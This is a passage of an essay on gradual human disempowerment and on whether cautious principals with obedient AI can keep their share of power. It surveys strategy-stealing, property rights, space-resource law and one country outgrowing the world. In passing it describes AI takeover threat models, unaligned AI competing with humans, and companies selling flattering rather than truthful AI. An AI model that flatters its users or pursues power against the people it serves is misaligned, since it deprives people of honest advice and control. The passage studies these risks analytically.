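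*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while human workers were still useful, institutions would still have a reason to look after people. AI has progressed rapidly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but their argument requires that progress to continue until people are needed for almost nothing.

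Another objection concerns who would lose if this progress occurs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that obedient AI would concentrate power in a few people's hands rather than take it from everyone. Human wages would disappear, but the owners of capital would still be human and would collect the income. Davidson sees no reason why competition would make them give up ownership. An owner could compete by letting AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight, and would still own the money.

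Davidson also doubts that the most powerful people would let competition ruin them. He expects a few dozen people to control the leading states and AI companies. If they had solved alignment, they could ask truthful AI advisers where their rivalry was heading. They would also deal with each other often enough to punish anyone who broke an agreement. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and take control of whatever the systems had gained. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

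In a reply beneath Davidson's notes, Kulveit denied that the argument depends on misalignment in the ordinary sense. He also rejected the idea that a few dozen people would be in control, since the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant. Britain's tax authority, for example, is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the monarch had a lot of say over the revenue and could spend it, but now he has very little. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may likewise end up signing whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that change.

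Another commenter thought the history of the monarchy supported the opposite conclusion. English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. Davidson similarly asked why officials wouldn't see the danger and change what their AI systems were for.

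Whether they could change it depends on who has the authority to instruct those systems. The sole owner of a firm plainly does. In a state, ministers, courts and voters may each have a claim to that authority, and an AI that faithfully serves the state's existing rules could refuse an order from any one of them. Broad delegation is therefore riskier for the people who run an institution than for someone who delegates the management of their own property. But the institution may benefit greatly, and it could outgrow others whose officials insist on making decisions themselves.

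Davidson then made the best case he could for a scenario in which everyone loses power even though alignment has been solved. In this scenario, companies could make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. Governments choose AI that justifies what they are already doing, and eventually nobody in power gets an honest warning. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still not very likely, partly because people would notice false statements they can check and partly because the companies' own employees would want the truth.

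A minority who did want the truth could hand everything to an AI that shares their values and let it compete. Davidson thinks this would preserve their share of the world's wealth. But he puts that share at less than 1%, and if humanity voted on what to do with the stars, they would lose. Some of them might also want real people to decide the future through discussion. Their AI could work out what people would decide that way, but it couldn't make everyone else take part.

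## The view that cautious principals can copy the winning strategy

A principal can let an obedient AI manage its wealth before deciding what the wealth is for. The AI can invest as aggressively as any rival's AI, even if the principal takes a century to decide. If this works, reflective principals needn't lose to expansionist ones, because they can do everything an expansionist does and then use the proceeds differently. Christiano calls the claim that this works the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from a proof about board games.

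### A proof about noughts and crosses

Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a method that always won. The first player could mark any square and then follow the same method as if she were second. If the method required a square she already held, she could mark any other free square instead. Her extra mark can't hurt her, so she would always win too. They can't both win, so the second player has no such method.

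The proof works only if both players have the same moves with the same results and an extra move never does harm. It fails for chess, where players sometimes have only moves that worsen their position.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor used a similar symmetry to study contests over power in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). In her model, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. If two players swap actions, they also swap shares, so a player's identity doesn't affect their share.

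Suppose one coalition has 99% of the players and its opponents have 1%. The coalition splits into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing one, and each group chooses its actions the way the opponents do. By symmetry, all 100 groups can expect the same share, so the opponents can expect 1% and the coalition 99%. The coalition doesn't have to be better organised than its opponents, because its members only need to coordinate within their own small group.

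Taylor's guarantee comes in steps. A coalition with half the players can secure half the total, one with two-thirds can secure two-thirds, one with three-quarters can secure three-quarters, and so on. A coalition between two steps is guaranteed only the lower share. For example, suppose five players have $2 each, and each picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller group, and nobody pays if all five pick the same colour. Two players form a team, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The remaining three do best by splitting two to one, but this leaves them with $5 of the $10, down from $6, because two of them can copy the team's plan but the third has nobody to pair with.

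Minorities have no guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number and everyone who named the most popular one shares the prize. If there are 100 numbers and a majority coalition secretly agrees on one at random, each outsider has a 1% chance of naming it. The outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they are 49% of the players.

So the symmetry argument holds for reflective principals only if they start with most of the resources. A minority can still copy methods that work equally well at any size, such as buying shares in the same companies as everyone else, but not methods that depend on outnumbering others, such as winning a vote or a war of attrition.

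### Keeping the proceeds flexible

In 2019, Christiano used Taylor's argument to ask whether humans who controlled 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep 99% of the future if AI systems with their own aims controlled the rest. He argued that they could if, for every strategy open to such an AI, a similarly sized group of humans had a matching strategy that would gain them as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that the holder can decide how to use later. He specified flexible influence because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

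If all AI is obedient, a reflective principal's rivals are other principals, perhaps expansionist ones, and its AI systems can have every ability that theirs have. Suppose an expansionist firm and a monastery each own $1 billion and let equally good AI systems reinvest everything at 5% a year, compounding continuously. After a century each has about $148 billion, even though the firm knew from the start that it wanted to keep growing and the monks spent the century debating what they wanted.

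Taylor pointed out that the best way to gather resources depends on circumstances such as location, so a principal copying a rival's plan would have to adapt it to its own position. She thought it wasn't obvious how to do that. Christiano, however, was imagining an AI that would use the same procedure the rival used to find its plan, rather than repeat the rival's moves. That procedure would produce a plan suited to the AI's own user. Dai suggested calling this "strategy matching".

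Christiano argues that actors can wait to use their influence, partly because the stars change over billions of years. He expects the far future to depend mainly on how much influence different preferences have, because today's decisions can hardly change what is achievable. They might bring forward the settlement of space by decades, which is very little on that timescale. A century of thought would therefore waste very little, unless whoever reaches distant resources first gets to keep them.

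He also gives an example of influence that can't be copied. A parliament's obscure rules might allow a manoeuvre that favours one set of values, with no equivalent for another. The losing side's only remedy might be to set up a different parliament.

### Thinking while the AI systems compete

Christiano developed the idea further in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while "competition" includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition will determine the outcome of deliberation, because people adopt whatever beliefs and delegate to whatever AI systems help them win.

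Two rivals could agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, since growth could give one of them an advantage later. They could instead think while their AI systems compete for them. Before AI, people could do this only to a limited extent, because spending thirty years fighting for market share changes a person. With aligned AI, the owners' own efforts would eventually add so little that they would have no reason to take part.

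Christiano imagines people using this time to raise new generations and change themselves gradually. He considers this community the main thread of the human story. Its members need their AI systems to protect them from outside competition, but they don't have to become stranger or cleverer as fast as their machines do.

Christiano sees persuasion as one of the weak points. People need to talk to one another to think well, but anyone they talk to may be trying to manipulate them. Each side then has a reason to become smarter quickly so that it can outwit the other. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but when they met again, neither would know whether the other had turned hostile. Christiano doesn't expect people to be able to fully separate thinking from competing here.

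Competition can also make compromise harder. Two people who don't know which of them will end up powerful have good reason to agree to treat each other well. But if they deliberate slowly while their AI systems race ahead, one may win before they reach an agreement and then have less reason to compromise. Christiano worries less about this and suggests some odd remedies, such as both sides refusing to look at the result until they have made a deal.

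Protecting people from competition also removes a check on their mistakes. A community that reasons badly would normally lose out to those that reason better, but if its AI systems preserve its share, it could spend a vast fortune on something none of its members likes. In the comments, Christiano contrasts a rosy view, in which a few groups go wrong and competition removes them, with a pessimistic one, in which nearly every group goes wrong and progress depends on competition. He doesn't see much evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He still favours decoupling, though losing the discipline of competition scares him.

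Expansionists have a reason to oppose the project. Christiano notes that people who want something from Earth to fill the universe, and don't care what, gain if competition keeps shaping what everyone wants.

### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano's 2019 post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He had in mind a contest between humans and unaligned AI, so some of the eleven matter less when every competitor is a principal with obedient AI.

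| Possible failure | Christiano's estimate | If every AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| AI that people can't align | The most important failure | Gone by assumption |
| Values drifting between generations | About a tenth as worrying as other drift | Affects human principals of every kind |
| Institutions with aims of their own | Real, but less worrying than AI alignment | Remains |
| Humans' need to stay alive | Extreme protection almost certainly unnecessary | Most rivals share the weakness |
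| Humans' openness to manipulation | Isolation would help but cost a lot | Hurts those who keep listening |
| Some values being easier to argue for | More important than manipulation of individual users | Remains |
| Bargaining that favours some values | Unsure, but possibly a big deal | Remains |
| Recklessness | Not a big deal | Remains |
| Simple values being easier to unite behind | Good governance could help | Remains, but may not favour expansionists |
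| Odd effects of simulated worlds | No clear reason to expect failure | Unclear |
| Caring about things besides the long run | Mostly a one-time loss | Remains |

Replacing an AI rival with a human one matters a great deal, partly because the human needs to stay alive. An AI that wants only paperclips could release a plague without harming itself, but an expansionist billionaire with an obedient AI would have to survive it.

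Institutions are a harder case because they may be the principals. If an effective company is easier to build around quarterly profit than around beauty, profit-driven companies will have an advantage. Christiano thought that institutions were much weaker than humans, and that companies behave badly mostly because influential people want the money. Both points would be weaker if AI systems ran the companies and few people could steer them.

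Reckless principals can use risky strategies because they don't mind the possible loss. Suppose a gamble has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. If 1,000 principals each stake everything on ten such gambles in a row, only about six will have anything left, but those six will together hold about six times what all 1,000 started with. Cautious principals can make the same gain without the ruin by pooling their money and placing small stakes on many separate gambles.

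Cautious principals can't spread the risk of a gamble that could kill everyone. If it fails, nobody is left to benefit from having held back, so in any future with survivors, the reckless have gained on the cautious. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Christiano, added that small groups have less reason to pay for things that benefit everyone. A principal that owns 1% of the world saves the full cost of any precaution it skips but bears only about 1% of the resulting damage to the world's wealth.

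Christiano nevertheless thought recklessness didn't matter much, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai replied that people who want everyone dead then belong on the list too, and Christiano agreed that wanting a barren universe is an advantage. But reckless people and people who want extinction need not be expansionist, and someone who wants to own as much as possible has a strong interest in the world surviving.

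**Bargaining.** Taylor's players divide a fixed total, but real rivals can also destroy it. Suppose principals with 1% of the world threaten to ruin it unless they get half. If the threat works, they gain 49% of the world. The principals with the other 99% can make the same threat, but they could gain at most the remaining 1%, so copying the strategy is almost useless to them. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was.

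Obedient AI could make such threats more believable if a principal can order its systems to carry them out even after the principal changes its mind. Such threats favor whoever minds the destruction least. An expansionist would lose everything it has by carrying out its threat, so the threat would be less believable than one from a group that wanted the world destroyed anyway.

If one set of values is easier to argue for than another, its holders can win people over in a way that others can't copy. A simple ideology could then draw people away from values that take longer to explain. Converts bring their resources with them, so an expansionist ideology could gain a larger share of resources even if its founders' investments did no better than anyone else's.

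Reflective principals are more exposed to manipulation than those that are sure of their aims and can ignore every new argument. While they are still deciding, they have to hear at least some arguments, including those that a rival's AI designed to mislead them. Their own AI could check arguments for tricks. Nobody knows whether persuasion favours expansion, and many people already find growth for its own sake unattractive.

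People with simple values may find it easier to coordinate. A hundred groups that each want a slightly different kind of flourishing have more to negotiate than a hundred that all want the most complex universe possible. Christiano expected groups with different preferences to reach efficient agreements eventually, because an inefficient agreement could be changed in ways everyone would prefer. Dai replied that coordination could remain hard, citing Hanson's view that governance is hard.

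This failure may not help expansionists much. Two states that each want more territory have equally simple values, but each wants the same land for itself. Simple values make agreement easier only if the actors who hold them don't care who carries them out.

**Other preferences.** Most people care about more than their influence over the distant future. Suppose reflective principals own 99% of everything but set aside only a tenth of their share for the long run, while an expansionist owns the other 1% and sets aside all of it. The expansionist then holds about 9% of the resources set aside for the future, and keeps that share if both reserves grow at the same rate.

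This is why Christiano calls the loss a one-time advantage for those who care more about the future. The loss is one-time only if the reflective principals leave their reserve alone. If they set no reserve apart and spend half of their 5% return every year, they fall behind by 2.5 percentage points a year, and the expansionist reaches half of all wealth in about 184 years. Dai suspected that people's inconsistency over time could upset Christiano's conclusion. Someone who always plans to start saving next year keeps falling behind.

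Dai also thought Christiano was too relaxed about even a one-time loss. If people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, they could miss out on much of what the universe could have offered because of it. Christiano answered that he worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to ruin it.

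Preferences about methods are more damaging to the assumption than a taste for luxury. A principal can keep its spending separate from its investments, but an objection to how investments make money limits which ones it can make. Christiano thought strong scruples of this kind would probably make the assumption fail unless the majority could stop the unscrupulous. Dai suggested that the most efficient way to gather resources might create minds that suffer, or that a rival might choose such a method because others wouldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure the second scenario was possible.

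He concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. Only four of the 23 readers who put a probability on this conclusion in the forum's poll went above 50%, and the median was 28%. They were judging a contest with unaligned AI, though, so some of their doubts may concern failures that obedient AI would remove.

### Rivals who want the race

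Christiano hoped that rivals would eventually stop wasting resources fighting each other. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith argues that this hope covers only some of the ways good values could lose, and that people too often treat two different problems as one.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about ending negative-sum competition, such as an arms race between two states that would both rather spend the money on something else. If the states can make promises that each believes, they can agree to stop, and better technology may help them make such promises.

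An agreement to slow down doesn't help against a rival that wants the race itself. Carlsmith imagines settlers arriving in a new galaxy who could burn most of it to reach the next one about 1% faster. A settler who wants to make paperclips would hate to do this, because it would use up material for paperclips. Two such settlers could agree to slow down. But a settler with locust-like values has no better use for the galaxy, so it would refuse the deal, and anyone who slowed down hoping it would do the same would lose ground.

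The burning might not give any advantage. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics, and that some people he knows expect every settler to reach the same top speed and then defend its galaxies easily. If defence were hard, locust-like settlers would also force their neighbours into an arms race, and the locusts would enjoy building the weapons.

Many expansionists aren't locusts in this sense. Someone who wants to own as many galaxies as possible loses by burning them, and would welcome a treaty that let everyone keep more, unlike someone who cares only about the speed of expansion. If all AI is obedient, a locust-like force also needs a principal who wants one, and few people would say they want to use up the universe as fast as possible. Carlsmith admitted to his audience that picking the one rival no agreement can satisfy is a little like cheating. The process that produces real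 competitors might never produce such a rival.

He still expects some pressure in that direction. An agent that first wanted power as a means to something else, but comes to value it for its own sake, may have an edge over one that keeps asking what the power is for. A principal can therefore become partly locust-like without anyone choosing it. For example, a charity's managers might start to judge it by the size of its endowment.

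Several of the other asymmetries on Carlsmith's list don't depend on locusts. A principal that doesn't care what its successors value needn't use resources to keep their values stable. One that doesn't need to protect frail human bodies can use fewer resources on defence. The most competitive political system might also be a tyranny. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal societies, which people often find reassuring, provides only about a hundred years of evidence, which is very little compared with the range of systems that might be possible.

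Less reflective agents, which Carlsmith also thinks might win, don't necessarily have worse values either. A firm that never checks whether its methods cause suffering may grow faster because of a mistake it would regret if it knew. An agreement could help if someone could first get the firm to look at the evidence, but the firm has gained from not looking.

### Whether a cautious principal would copy it

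A reflective principal that is unsure only about its ultimate goals can copy nearly all of the winning strategy. It may not know whether it wants cathedrals, new planets or a trillion happy minds, but more money will help with all of them. It loses almost nothing by taking time to think, because its AI keeps investing in the meantime.

Some resources are less flexible than money, though. Dai worried that the race for influence would use up things that people later discover they wanted. A principal that suspects it might come to value wilderness can't preserve that option if it covers its land with data centres. It could leave a tenth of the land alone, as it might set aside a tenth of its wealth for luxuries, but that works only if a tenth is enough.

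A principal can lose even more ground by pausing over questions about means. Suppose one with half of all resources stops growing for ten years to find out whether the digital workers it planned to use can suffer. It would end up with about 45% of all resources if everyone else grew by 2% a year, but only about 14% if they grew by 20%. Its AI systems could investigate while it grew by other methods, and they might find the answer in weeks rather than years. Either would reduce the loss. But the faster everyone else grows, the more of its share the principal loses for each year it waits.

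If the principal finds that the workers can't suffer, it can use them and grow as fast as everyone else, so it loses no more share. If it finds that they can, it has to use something more expensive, and it keeps losing share for as long as its rivals don't ask whether the workers can suffer or don't care. It could copy their strategy at any time, but it doesn't, because it doesn't think a larger share of the future is worth using workers that can suffer.

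## The view that property rights and law protect those who grow slowly

A principal that refuses to copy its rivals' strategy will lose share, but it may lose nothing else if its rivals respect its property. People who take this view accept that slow growers will own a smaller fraction of a much richer world. They argue that the loss is only relative if property is secure, and that most people can accept a relative loss.

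Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a blog post about what kind of robots people should want. He compares living among much more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she looks for low prices, people she likes and protection from theft. She doesn't need the locals to share her values. Hanson expects that if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, people's "retirement income" will buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in the new world.

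If all AI is obedient, the neighbours of an actor who grows slowly are other principals and their machines. A retired couple can live beside an expansionist who wants every field in the county, as long as he has to buy the fields and they can refuse to sell. He has a reason to accept their refusal, because he relies on the same courts to protect his own fields from other expansionists.

### Owners and tenants

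Suppose a family owns 10% of the land on an island and never sells. The other islanders buy robots and become a thousand times richer. The family still owns 10% of the land, and it can live there as before or rent some of it out at the new, higher rents. A tenant has no such protection. If rent takes a third of his income, and rents rise by 20% a year while his income rises by 2%, rent will take all of his income in about seven years, without anyone breaking a contract or using force.

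People who own investments can live on the returns, and a fixed level of spending takes a smaller share of those returns when growth is faster. Suppose a monastery has $1 billion invested and spends $50 million a year. At a 5% return it spends its whole income, so the fund never grows and its share of the world's growing wealth shrinks towards zero. At a 50% return the same spending takes a tenth of its income in the first year and a smaller fraction every year after that. In the long run the monastery has about nine-tenths of what it would have had if it had spent nothing. In a fast-growing economy, then, a principal with modest and fixed tastes could keep most of its share without competing to expand.

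A stronger version of this argument implies that nobody's share would change much. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises it from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich by working. Everyone has about equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune grows at about the same rate and today's inequalities last for ever.

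### What happened to the landed aristocracy

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that owners could keep up. European aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players. If owning capital were enough, he argues, they should have come to own the factories and railways.

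One reason they didn't is that the new forms of capital earned far more than farmland. Spreading their money across the existing economy wouldn't have been enough, because much of the growth came from firms that didn't exist yet. Many of those firms began with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders never had a chance to buy a large stake. Landlords also couldn't charge the full amount a site was worth to an industrialist, because they knew how much wheat a field would yield but had little idea what a factory on it would earn.

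Millidge adds that small losses of share compound. In his simplified picture, each round of growth is much larger than the last, and newcomers capture part of it. If the old owners capture 99% of each round, their share falls to half after 69 rounds. He thinks the true figure is probably below 50%, which would leave them with less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth shortens the rounds. The loss is relative, and he expects that people might live far better than now even as their share of the economy approaches zero.

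His newcomers are AI agents that accumulate their own wealth, and he also expects AI managers to run companies with little regard for shareholders. Neither happens if every AI is obedient and only principals own property. A LessWrong commenter replying to the essay imagined an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats who owned a given percentage of the capital also had the same percentage of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Such aristocrats would probably have kept most of what they had.

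However, wealth could still shift from one principal to another. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect new founders to stop overtaking established fortunes once the founders are AI systems that investors own. But they also expect the best investments to remain closed to small investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and only large investors can easily buy into them. A small fortune may therefore grow more slowly than a large one even if its owner spends none of it. This disadvantage comes from the size of the fortune, though, so it would affect a small expansionist but not a large monastery.

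Other commenters on Millidge's essay disagreed about the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied with a list of dynasties ruined by industrialisation, conquest or revolution, and warned against counting only the survivors. Location also mattered. The Grosvenor family acquired fields west of London through a marriage in 1677, kept much of the land, which is now Mayfair and Belgravia, and remains among the richest in Britain. Owners of wheat fields also had secure title, but they did much worse because their land lost value when cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s.

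### Lawful ways to lose ground

An owner can keep her property and still be priced out of other things she needs. Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel. They think this share could stay low for a long time, then rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. A family with a tenth of all natural resources would therefore get about 0.5% of world income at first, and 10% if the share reached 100%. Until then, it would be bidding against the owners of the robot factories for everything it couldn't produce itself.

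How much this hurts slow growers depends on whether the rich want the same things they do. Trammell and Patel expect quadrillionaires to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but to have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City. Electricity is more worrying because hospitals and data centres both need it. A slow grower could protect itself by owning its power supply, or by holding a little of every important resource rather than a lot of one.

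An owner can also sell, so the family on the island keeps its 10% only if no heir ever does. At 25 years per generation, 230 years is about nine generations. If each has a 90% chance of keeping the land, the chance that all nine keep it is only 39%. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy, heirs who squandered a fortune could never earn it back. They expect the rich to tie up more of their wealth in trusts that limit what heirs can spend. An obedient AI could make an excellent trustee, but a reflective principal has reason to be wary of such a trust, because terms that prevent foolish heirs from selling may also prevent wise heirs from changing what the money is for.

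Politics can also threaten slow growers through taxes. Suppose the monastery's land is worth $10 million and the local property tax is 1% a year, so it pays $100,000. If robot factories raise the land's value to $10 billion, the tax rises to $100 million. The monks would have to build factories, lease the land to someone who will, or sell, even though the government has treated every owner alike and nobody has infringed their title. Similarly, the British Parliament raised the top rate of estate duty from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919, and many landowning families sold land to pay it.

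Fast growers could buy political influence and use it to change the rules further in their favour. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI capable of replacing workers strengthens those who already have power and weakens society's incentives to care about everyone else. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but extreme case in which AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

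If slow growers still had most of the votes, they could instead tax large fortunes more heavily than small ones. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring everyone to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, which would stop the heaviest savers from outgrowing the rest. But owners would respond by investing in other places. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so he puts all his new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return were 5%, or after a year if it were 100%. Robot factories don't need a local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or outer space. The country that attracted the most capital might then outgrow the others until they no longer dared to impose sanctions on it.

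Some replies to Trammell and Patel concern steps that this argument takes for granted. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) discusses their claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The first claim matters a great deal to slow growers, because if human work keeps its value, even a tenant without savings can sell his labour, and falling behind in property harms him much less.

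### Claims on what nobody owns

Secure title protects only what somebody already owns. If most future wealth lies in things nobody owns yet, the rule for claiming them could matter more than the protection of existing property. Four simple rules are first possession, equal shares, an auction and a lottery. Suppose an asteroid contains $100 billion of metal, and a slow-growing group has 10% of the world's people but 1% of its wealth.

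| Rule | Who gets the asteroid | What the slow-growing group can expect |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | Whoever reaches it first | Little or nothing |
| Equal shares | Everyone | $10 billion |
| Auction with proceeds shared equally | The highest bidder | A tenth of the winning bid |
| Lottery with one ticket each | Whoever draws the winning ticket | A 10% chance of $100 billion |

First possession is the only one of these rules that rewards speed in itself. It also encourages waste. If ten equally capable firms race for the asteroid, each has a 10% chance of a $100 billion prize and will spend up to $10 billion on the attempt. Together they could spend nearly as much as the metal is worth. But first possession is simple to apply, and it doesn't require an authority with the power to hold an auction.

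Under the other rules, expansionists could still end up with the asteroid, but they would have to buy it from whoever received it. The slow growers would get money to invest, and their share of total wealth would fall less.

Equal division requires deciding who gets a share. If each state gets one, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people get as much as all of India. If each person gets one, groups gain by having more children, or by making more copies if the law ever counts uploads as people. An auction is fair to slow growers only if they receive part of the proceeds, because otherwise the richest bidder wins and the losers get nothing. Even a fair lottery can give away something that belonged to someone else. In the early nineteenth century, the US state of Georgia held lotteries for land that had belonged to the Creek and Cherokee nations.

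Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "not subject to national appropriation", whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A state therefore can't acquire part of the Moon by planting a flag or building a base there. But the treaty doesn't settle whether a company that digs up lunar ice owns the ice.

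Several countries have since settled that question for their own companies. A 2015 American law lets citizens own, use and sell any space resources they lawfully obtain, although the United States disclaims sovereignty over the places the resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed laws recognising such ownership in 2017, 2019 and 2021 respectively. Dozens of states have signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding American-led agreement from 2020 on the same principle. An earlier treaty, the 1979 Moon Agreement, declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for the benefits to be shared equitably, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

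These national laws come close to a rule of first possession for anything a company can extract, though they don't grant ownership of the ground. This privilege may be modest for a mine, but it is very large for a solar collector, because a panel shades everything behind it. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a principal that owned a tenth of the planet's surface would receive less than a ten-billionth of the total. If others claimed the rest, its relative displacement would be almost complete even if nobody touched its land. The treaty may not prevent this for long, since a state can leave it a year after giving notice.

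### Growing past everyone else

Tom Davidson considers how far a country could get without attacking anyone in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His first argument depends on growth that gets faster as an economy gets bigger. If AI can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more AI and robots, which produce more output and so more AI and robots. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

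output after *t* years = *Y* ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*)

where *Y* is a country's output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Two countries that differ only in size then grow further and further apart. The table shows economies that start at 60 and 40, with *k* set so that the larger one grows at 1% a year to begin with.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
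|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller country almost triples its output, so it falls behind only in relative terms. The equation can't hold forever, because it gives the larger country infinite output in year 100. It describes a period of acceleration that ends when the economy approaches some physical limit.

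Davidson then raises objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so the relevant size is that of a trading bloc. A country with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other, so it would need to start with more than half. He thinks the United States could pass that threshold, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it from about 25% of world output to about 70%. No country can make everything it needs, but one that expected to double its output every year might accept a brief, sharp loss to cut itself off from trade.

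Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously, because followers can copy what the leader had to invent. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An AI built in California might show workers in a German factory how to make robots, which would then build more robots there. To outgrow everyone, the leader would have to forbid many sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably do this, but only with a concerted effort. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc led by the United States that extends its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

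That conclusion is better for slow growers than the equation alone implies, because ordinary greed among the leader's own companies helps everyone else keep up. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay was less hopeful, because once AI systems replace human researchers, no humans will have secrets to leak. The commenter thought even a small nation with a big enough head start could then outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

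Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind. Davidson thinks the bloc might go ahead anyway if a shared ideology held it together or if its members could make binding promises. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

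His second argument concerns unclaimed resources, especially in space. He thinks a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim 90% of the solar system, though he isn't sure. Even if every country claimed resources only in proportion to its output, one that made its claims during a temporary lead could stay ahead after the others caught up technologically.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he thinks is unlikely but plausible. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world.

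Throughout, he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. A government that expects its share to fall from 40% to 2% might use force before year 99.

### When the strong would gain by taking

The argument so far relies on the assumption that everybody obeys the law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, another reply to Trammell and Patel, complains that debates about AI and the economy often rest on key assumptions that nobody states, some of them absurd. The survival of property law is an obvious candidate. According to Slashdot's summary of *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson thinks it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property laws stay the same. The contradiction is less clear if the AI is obedient, because it won't overturn the law unless its principals tell it to, though some of them might.

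Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, study a similar problem between humans and AI systems with goals of their own. They argue that a promise to leave the other side alone isn't credible if one side gains exactly what the other loses, especially as their relative abilities change. Trade is more stable because both sides keep gaining from it. They therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue.

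Trade can continue even if one side is better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long. The argument fails if the weaker side's work uses up a resource the stronger side is short of. An AI short of energy would rather do the work itself than leave humans the energy they need to live.

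Slow-growing owners are in a weaker position than the accountant, because anyone who harms her loses her future work. A rival who seizes land from a passive owner living on rent gets the land and loses little except a clear conscience and a good reputation with everyone else.

Growing inequality makes it easier for the strong to rob a slow grower, but it also gives them less reason to, because the slow grower's property is worth less to them. A trillionaire would gain little by robbing a pensioner and would frighten his trading partners. He has more reason to do it if the pensioner's house stands on the only deposit of a metal he needs.

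**Fighting without a court.** The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out when people who can take each other's property would still reach a stable balance. In the model in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer has each contestant divide its resources between producing things and fighting to seize or defend resources. He had in mind such cases as gold miners and claim jumpers in California, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and animals that defend territories. If two contestants put efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, then

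first contestant's share = *F*₁^*m* ÷ (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. A contestant that puts twice as much into fighting as its rival wins 59% of the resources if *m* is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 80% if it is 2.

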